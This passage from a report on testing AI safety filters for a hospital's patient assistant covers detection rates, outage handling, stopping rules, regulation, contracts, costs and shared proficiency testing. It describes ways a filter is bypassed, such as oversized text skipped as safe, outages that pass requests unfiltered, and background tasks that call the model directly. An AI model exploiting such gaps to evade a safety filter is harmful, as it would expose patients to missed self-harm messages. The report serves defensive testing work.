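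The second model's scores are more useful for ranking verdicts than for measuring the filter. Even the best-calibrated version had an average gap of about 20 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against reading the scores as an estimate of the filter's accuracy in use. They could hold errors to 10% by keeping only the highest-scoring verdicts, but this left just 24–36% of all verdicts, depending on the filter.

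If the vendor's figures held, about 99% of the filter's verdicts at the hospital would be right, which leaves much less room for improvement. Suppose a second model wrongly doubted only 5% of the harmless messages that the filter lets through. Each week it would flag about 985 harmless messages, along with at most five real misses. None of the 13 datasets consists of patients' messages, so the hospital couldn't assume the second model would do even that well.

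CorrectGuard can help a deployer decide which verdicts to check again, but it can't replace a labelled local test set. A service that bars staff from reading ordinary traffic can still run controls, watch for sudden changes in how often the filter flags messages, and ask some users for permission to review their messages.

### When the filter times out or fails

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that if its filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The reply has the normal success code, so the customer's software has to check for a separate error message. If a customer requests a moderation check along with a model's answer and OpenAI can't complete the check, it returns an error in place of the scores.

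A filter can also skip a message because of its size. According to Google's release notes, Model Armor automatically skips text and files above 4 MB. Software that treats "skipped" as "safe" would let these through.

Even short failures reduce the detection rate. If the filter times out on 1% of messages and the assistant answers them anyway, the hospital will miss about one more self-harm message a week.

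The deployer can often choose what happens when the filter fails. For example, WSO2's gateway software, which sits between applications and models, lets customers set error handling separately for requests and answers. During an outage, the hospital should have the assistant hold its reply, show the patient an emergency number and send the message to a nurse. A four-hour outage would affect about 480 messages on average, two or three of them about self-harm, and one nurse could read them all in under three hours. A full day's messages would take 16 hours to read, so in a longer outage the hospital should switch the assistant off and send messages to the ordinary staff inbox. Laboratories likewise have to write down in advance what they will do if a test system stops working.

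*Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), from AI in Testing Daily, a podcast for software testers, recommends that testers trigger a timeout or server error during a conversation and confirm that the application stops safely and logs the failure. They should also check that no background task can bypass the filter by calling the model directly.

### Complaints and incidents

Patients, relatives and nurses will notice some misses that aren't in the samples. Staff need one place to report them. Each report should record the message, its score, the filter version and whether the message was within the verified range. A miss on a long message points to a different problem from a miss on a short one.

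If the filter misses five messages a week and people notice a quarter of them, the hospital should get one or two reports a week. At that rate, five or more confirmed reports in one week would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the hospital should retest the filter if it gets that many. A week without reports is only weak evidence that the filter is working, because people don't notice most of the misses.

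The hospital can also look for misses after a patient comes in with self-harm. A clinician could read the messages the patient sent in the previous 30 days and check how the filter labelled them. Staff should add any misses to the working portion of the test set. Laboratories do a similar check when they find a serious abnormality in a patient's cervical smear, because they must then review that patient's available negative results from the previous five years.

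### When to stop using the filter

The hospital should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a live product to defend. If it suspends the filter, it must also suspend the assistant's automatic replies, because an assistant with no filter is worse than one with a poor filter. Messages then go straight to staff until the problem is fixed.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Two clear controls get wrong verdicts on one day, or one fails again on resubmission | Suspend at once |
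| An untested version appears in live use | Run the stored test the same day, and suspend if it fails |
| A six-month retest finds 12–14 misses in 179 | Continue, but have nurses read everything that the second model marks, and test again under rules set in advance |
| A six-month retest finds 15 or more misses | Return to an earlier version that passed, or suspend |
| Fewer than one flag in six is correct for four weeks | Choose a new cutoff and retest, or replace the filter |

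One named person should be able to suspend the service without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee. Before restarting it, that person confirms that staff have found the cause of the problem, that the controls pass again, and that nurses have reviewed the messages sent since the last successful control.

### The hospital's first year

| When | Check | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | One plain self-harm message through the assistant | None |
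| Every day | The 40-message control set | None unless a control fails |
| Every week | Counts of correct and false flags; 230 random unflagged messages and 100 that the second model marked | 2 hours |
| Every three months | An outage rehearsal; a review of complaints, incidents and self-harm admissions | Varies |
| Month 6 | A full retest on 179 recent self-harm messages; the first full test of long messages; a comparison of the group's hospitals | 26 hours for the full retest |
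| Month 12 | Another full retest and hospital comparison; a review of the pass marks and verified range | 26 hours for the full retest |
| After any listed event | The matching test from the table of events | None if labelled messages exist |

In the 26 hours, two people can read about 2,300 messages that the second model selects, at 20 seconds each. The retests don't need new harmless messages, because the nurses' weekly counts already provide the current version's false-alarm rate. The comparison among hospitals follows the rule that a laboratory running the same test at several sites must compare the sites' results twice a year.

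Over the year, the weekly samples and the two full retests take about 150 hours of reading, in addition to the flagged messages.

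## What laws and contracts require, and what shared testing could take over

Laboratories verify their tests because federal law requires it. Of four sets of rules and guidance that matter to organizations deploying filters in late 2026, only one requires testing before use, and it applies only to US federal agencies.

| Rules | Binding on deployers? | Must the deployer test before use? |
|---|---|---|
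| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but it must monitor the system in use |
| US bank guidance on models | No | No, though the guidance calls validation sound practice |
| US federal agency rules, high-impact AI | Yes, since April 2026 | Yes |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance for hospitals | No | No, though the guidance recommends local validation |

### The EU AI Act

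The Act separates the provider, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system "in accordance with the instructions for use", assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, the data must be "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A deployer could do all of this without measuring the filter's detection rate on its own messages.

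These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The firm's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 26, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

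Most safety filters would not be high-risk by themselves. A self-harm filter that decides which patients a nurse sees first might be, because the Act's list includes triage systems for emergency health care. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A European hospital that instructed a general language model to triage patients could therefore have to do the testing that the Act normally leaves to the vendor.

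### US banks

Banks have been checking the models they buy for longer than most industries have. In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls validating vendor products "an important element of model risk management", even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank can't wait, it should limit how it uses the model or watch it more closely.

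This is close to what a laboratory does, but it is only advice. The guidance states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI. A small classifier that returns a score probably falls within it, while a general language model acting as a judge does not, even though that kind of filter depends most on the bank's own instructions and so most needs local testing.

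In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework that does cover generative AI. OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, and lists testing and vendor risk among 16 topics for its examiners to consider. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements but shows what examiners may ask about. Examiners had already begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank that relies on an untested filter breaks no rule in either document, but it may struggle to answer its examiner's questions.

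### Federal agencies

The closest equivalent to the laboratory rule is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies. Under the memorandum, agencies "must develop pre-deployment testing" for any high-impact use of AI, meaning one whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that a use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for assessing patients' risk or blocking protected speech. A self-harm filter at a federal veterans' hospital would probably count as high-impact.

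If a vendor keeps its model secret, the agency must still test it by another method, "such as querying the AI service and observing the outputs" or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The agency also needs a reviewer who did not help develop the system and a signature from the person who accepts the risk. It must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

Like the laboratory regulation, the memorandum sets no sample size or pass mark. It applies to a use of AI as a whole, so an agency could test a patient assistant without measuring the filter separately. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in writing. If an agency sends its test data to the vendor, it should withhold the labels and calculate the error rates itself, so that the vendor isn't grading its own filter.

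Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on its compliance for 90 high-impact uses already in service and withdrew or retired four others.
- NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use.
- The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them.
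- Five departments neither answered FedScoop's questions nor posted an updated inventory. One was Health and Human Services, whose own agency CMS enforces the laboratory rule.

Reclassification can be legitimate. The two Energy Department uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, which may well have no direct effect on anyone's rights or safety. But an agency that classifies its own systems can avoid testing by choosing the lower category. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September, its inspector general called for better classifications, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

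### Hospitals

The invented hospital group is private, so the federal memorandum doesn't apply to it. The most relevant guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. They call it an "initial, high-level document". It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a product and whether local validation is possible, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. A summary in the medical journal JAMA, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), includes the advice to "test on local data".

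The guidance is voluntary, according to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues. The guidance also lets hospitals decide what counts as local validation. Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development* quotes a statement that policies on validation are "to be flexibly interpreted". A hospital could satisfy that with ten messages typed by a nurse or with the full test on 179 self-harm messages.

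### Enforcement over accuracy claims

Regulators have acted against vendors whose figures they considered false or unsupported. Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Evolv in November 2024 and a proposed order against Workado in April 2025.

| Company and product | What it claimed | What the regulator alleged | What the settlement requires |
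|---|---|---|---|
| **Pieces**, which sells AI summaries of hospital records | A "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals | Pieces must define the accuracy measures it advertises, explain how it calculates them, and warn customers about known risks |
| **Evolv**, which sells AI weapon scanners | The scanner detects weapons while ignoring harmless belongings | The scanner missed weapons in schools, including a knife later used in a stabbing, and flagged harmless items | Evolv must stop making misleading claims about detection, false alarms and test results, and let some schools cancel their contracts |
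| **Workado**, which sold a detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | Accuracy on general text was only 53%, because the model was suited to academic writing | Workado must have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, keep that evidence, and notify customers |

All three cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. Pieces denied that its figures were wrong.

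The Workado case is the closest to a safety filter, because the product sorted text into two classes and allegedly failed on text unlike its training data. Customers could have discovered a gap this large by testing the product on 20 texts. A detector that is right 53% of the time would classify at least 18 correctly in only about one in 2,000 such tests, while one that is right 98% of the time would do so in more than 99% of them.

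A hospital could not have checked the Pieces claim so easily, because showing that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries would take about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, by the rule of three. A hospital can still ask Pieces how it arrived at such a figure, and the settlement now requires the company to answer.

Enforcement helps honest vendors compete, but it does little for a deployer that must decide this month, because the cases came after customers had bought the products. The cases also concerned the vendors' statements, so a vendor can reduce its legal risk by publishing no error rates, which leaves buyers with less to verify. Contracts can deal with that problem, because a hospital can refuse to buy unless the vendor states an error rate.

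### Contract terms

Standard terms include few guarantees about accuracy. Alibaba releases Qwen3Guard under the Apache 2.0 licence, "as is" and without warranties. Cloud vendors usually promise in their service-level agreements that a service will be available for a stated share of the month, and offer credits if it isn't. A filter that answers every request on time would meet such an agreement even if it missed half the self-harm messages.

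A vendor's terms can also restrict testing and the publication of results. AWS's service terms let customers benchmark its services, but a customer who publishes the results must include everything needed to replicate them and let AWS benchmark the customer's products. Google Cloud's terms have similar conditions. Under these terms, a hospital could run a local test on its patients' messages but would struggle to publish the results, because it can't publish the messages. As Young noted, some vendors' terms restrict adversarial testing, so a customer may need separate permission to attack a filter.

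Large buyers can negotiate contract terms. A companion OMB memorandum, M-25-22, directs agencies to write contracts that let them regularly evaluate an AI system's performance and risks, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. M-25-21 adds that contracts should prohibit vendors from using agency data to improve their commercial products without express permission. The hospital needs the same protection for its sealed test set.

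The hospital group might ask for these terms:

| Term | What the hospital asks for |
|---|---|
| **Stated performance** | At least 95% detection and at most 1% false alarms, with the version, mode, cutoff and definition of self-harm written into the contract |
| **Right to test** | Unlimited tests on its own messages, including attacks by named specialists |
| **Right to publish** | Publication of error counts, version and settings, after the vendor has had 30 days to comment |
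| **Notice of changes** | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, and access to the old version for 90 days after the change |
| **Test data** | No storage of test messages and no training on them |
| **Remedies** | Cancellation without a fee, and a refund for the unused period, if the filter fails two tests in a row |

The hospital raised its cutoff from 0.50 to 0.60 after its own tests, so the contract should name 0.60. Otherwise, the vendor could argue that it promised 95% only at its default setting.

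The remedy requires two failed tests because a good filter sometimes fails one by chance. Suppose a failure means 15 or more misses in 179 self-harm messages, the result that contradicts the vendor's claim. A filter that truly detects 95% would fail a single test 3.6% of the time. If one failure were enough to end the contract, two retests a year would give the vendor about a 7% chance of losing it unfairly each year. That filter would fail both of two independent tests about once in 800 pairs, while a filter that detects 85% would fail both nearly every time. The hospital can still suspend the filter after the first failure, because its duty to protect patients doesn't depend on proving that the vendor broke a promise.

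Many vendors will refuse some of these terms, especially for a single customer. The most important one to keep is notice of changes, because the hospital can measure performance itself but won't know to retest after a change it hasn't been told about. A refund is worth less than it seems, because vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees, however much harm a missed message causes.

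### What verification costs the hospital group

The estimate below covers the first full test in English. It assumes that:

- the hospital needs 379 self-harm messages, 200 for the working portion and 179 for the sealed one;
- a second model finds candidates, 8.1% of which are truly about self-harm, so nurses read about 4,700;
- nurses also read 3,000 randomly chosen other messages, which supply the harmless items and reveal some of what the second model missed;
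- two nurses read every message, at 20 seconds each, and disagree on 5% of the candidates;
- an hour costs $80 for a nurse, $200 for a psychiatrist and $120 for an engineer or statistician.

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labelling policy and training the nurses | 40 | $3,200 |
| Reading 4,700 candidates twice | 52 | $4,160 |
| Reading 3,000 other messages twice | 33 | $2,640 |
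| A psychiatrist settling 235 disagreements, at three minutes each | 12 | $2,400 |
| Extracting messages, removing identities, running the tests and analysing the results | 80 | $9,600 |
| **Total** | **217** | **$22,000** |

Reading speed is the least certain assumption. If each message took a minute to read, the total would rise to about $36,000. A Spanish test at the same cutoff would need only 179 self-harm messages and about 1,000 harmless ones, with no working portion. If the second model finds candidates equally well in Spanish, two nurses would read about 2,200 candidates and the 1,000 harmless messages, adding about 36 hours, or $2,900.

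The first year's monitoring takes about 150 hours of reading, which costs $12,000. With another 40 hours of an engineer's time, the first-year total comes to roughly $39,000. Reading the 294 messages that the filter would flag each week, at three minutes each, takes 764 hours a year and costs about $61,000. A hospital group that can afford that reading, which proper use of the filter requires, can probably also afford to verify the filter.

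The main obstacle for a small clinic is time, not money. At the same base rate, a clinic that receives 500 messages a week gets two or three about self-harm. Collecting 179 of these would take about 16 months even if staff found every one, and collecting 379 would take nearly three years. By then the vendor would probably have replaced the filter.

### Who should do the testing

Each deployer has reason to run its own tests, because nobody else has its messages and results from elsewhere can't show whether a filter suits them. Qwen3Guard-8B's detection rate varied by about 60 percentage points between test sets, and two hospitals needed very different cutoffs for the same sepsis model. Local testing also catches faults in the deployer's own installation, which no vendor's tests would cover.

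But many deployers have too few messages, no statistician and little time. They also have a conflict of interest, because a team that has promised to launch in March has reasons to accept a weak result, as van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described. Local testing wastes effort when hundreds of customers separately discover the same fault.

A vendor can avoid that duplication by testing once for all its customers. It also knows the filter's weak points, can afford labels in many languages, and is the only party that can fix the faults it finds. The EU Act puts most of the testing on vendors for these reasons. But a vendor profits from a good result, and it chooses the definition of harm, the test items and the figures it publishes. Stronger rules on accuracy claims would reduce this problem, but the vendor would still lack its customers' messages to test on.

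A shared body, such as an association of hospitals, could pool its members' messages and split the cost of testing. Twenty clinics with 500 messages a week each would together receive 50 self-harm messages a week, enough to collect the 179 needed for a test in about four weeks. If 50 hospital groups each paid $22,000 for a first test, they would spend $1.1 million in total. A shared test that cost ten times as much as one group's, or $220,000, would cost each group $4,400.

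Messages pooled from many hospitals may not represent those at any particular one. Sharing patients' messages also raises privacy problems, and the test items must be kept from vendors. The central body would need to be independent of vendors too, since they are the most obvious source of funding. These difficulties are serious, but laboratories have run a similar system for decades.

### How laboratory proficiency testing works

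Once a laboratory is using a test, proficiency testing checks its results with samples from outside. For many common tests, US laboratories must enrol in a programme that CMS has approved. It usually works like this:

1. Three times a year, the programme sends every participating laboratory five samples. The laboratory doesn't know the correct results.
2. Staff test the samples in the same way as patients' samples. They may not discuss the results with another laboratory before the deadline or send the samples to one.
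3. The programme compares each answer with the result that reference laboratories or most participants obtained. For most tests, a laboratory needs 80% to pass.
4. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, must correct the problem and may have to stop offering the test.

Five samples are far too few to measure an error rate. A laboratory that gave the right answer only half the time would have about a 19% chance of getting at least four of the five right. The programme is useful because the samples come from outside, every laboratory receives the same ones, and a laboratory whose results differ from the rest learns that something is wrong.

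A version for safety filters could use many more items, because text can be copied for free. Suppose 30 hospitals use the same filter, and a shared body sends each of them the same 100 new self-harm messages and 200 harmless ones. Each hospital submits them through a test account on its live assistant, mixed with ordinary traffic so that the vendor can't easily recognize them. If 29 hospitals catch between 88 and 93 of the self-harm messages and one catches 61, that hospital has probably chosen the wrong mode, kept an old version or cut off long messages. Testing alone, it might never have found the fault, because it could have mistaken the 61% catch rate for a weakness of the filter.

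The shared testing body couldn't treat the majority answer as correct, as laboratory programmes often do. Thirty copies of one filter will miss the same messages, so a majority vote would count each shared miss as correct. Clinicians would have to label every item before the testing round.

### Benchmarks and certification schemes

Nobody appears to run such rounds for safety filters yet. The existing alternatives each do part of the job:

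| | Laboratory proficiency testing | Public benchmarks | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is tested** | Each laboratory's own staff and equipment | A product in the researchers' setup | A product, or an organization's procedures |
| **Test items** | New each round, with answers withheld | Usually public | Vary by scheme |
| **Frequency** | Usually three times a year | Whenever somebody reruns it | At certification and renewal |
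| **Result of failure** | The laboratory may have to stop the test | A low ranking | No certificate |

GuardBench, which Bassani and Sanchez published in 2024, is one of the largest public benchmarks for filters. It combines 40 safety datasets and comes with software that runs them automatically. It also adds prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish, so it is useful for shortlisting filters for those languages. But like BELLS-O, it tests the product rather than the customer's installation, and vendors can train on its items because anyone can download them.

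A shared test can keep a large number of its prompts secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, hides about half of the 24,000 prompts in its AILuminate benchmark. The prompts cover 12 types of harm, including suicide and self-harm. However, the benchmark grades chatbots' answers, so a filter vendor couldn't use the grade as a detection rate.

Certificates often cover procedures instead of performance. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, shows that an organization has a system for managing AI. A vendor could hold that certificate and still sell a filter that misses 40% of self-harm messages. The Joint Commission and CHAI plan a voluntary AI certification for health systems, according to 24x7, a magazine for medical equipment managers. That certification would help patients more if it required hospitals to submit error counts from a local test or a shared round of testing,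 because a written validation policy is much easier to produce than test results.

### Dividing the work

The most sensible arrangement gives each party the tests that it alone can do well:

| Party | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| **Vendor** | Publishes both error rates with the settings, definitions and counts behind them; tests every new version; warns customers before changing anything |
| **Shared body** | Keeps sealed test sets in several languages; runs regular rounds; pays specialists to attack the filters; publishes results for each version |
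| **Deployer** | Measures false alarms on its own messages; tests detection locally if it has enough cases; checks its installation; decides whether to use the filter |

How much testing a deployer should do itself depends on its size. The hospital group should do the full local test, because it can collect enough messages and afford to label them. A medium-sized hospital could rely on the shared body for most of the evidence on detection and run a smaller local test with 59 self-harm messages. If the filter misses no more than four, the test shows detection above 85%. The hospital should still measure its own false-alarm rate, since harmless messages are easy to collect anywhere.

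Until a shared body exists, the small clinic can't get good evidence about how many of its own patients' messages a filter would miss. A simpler safeguard is to have one nurse read all 500 messages, which takes under three hours a week, and use the filter only to decide which ones the nurse reads first.
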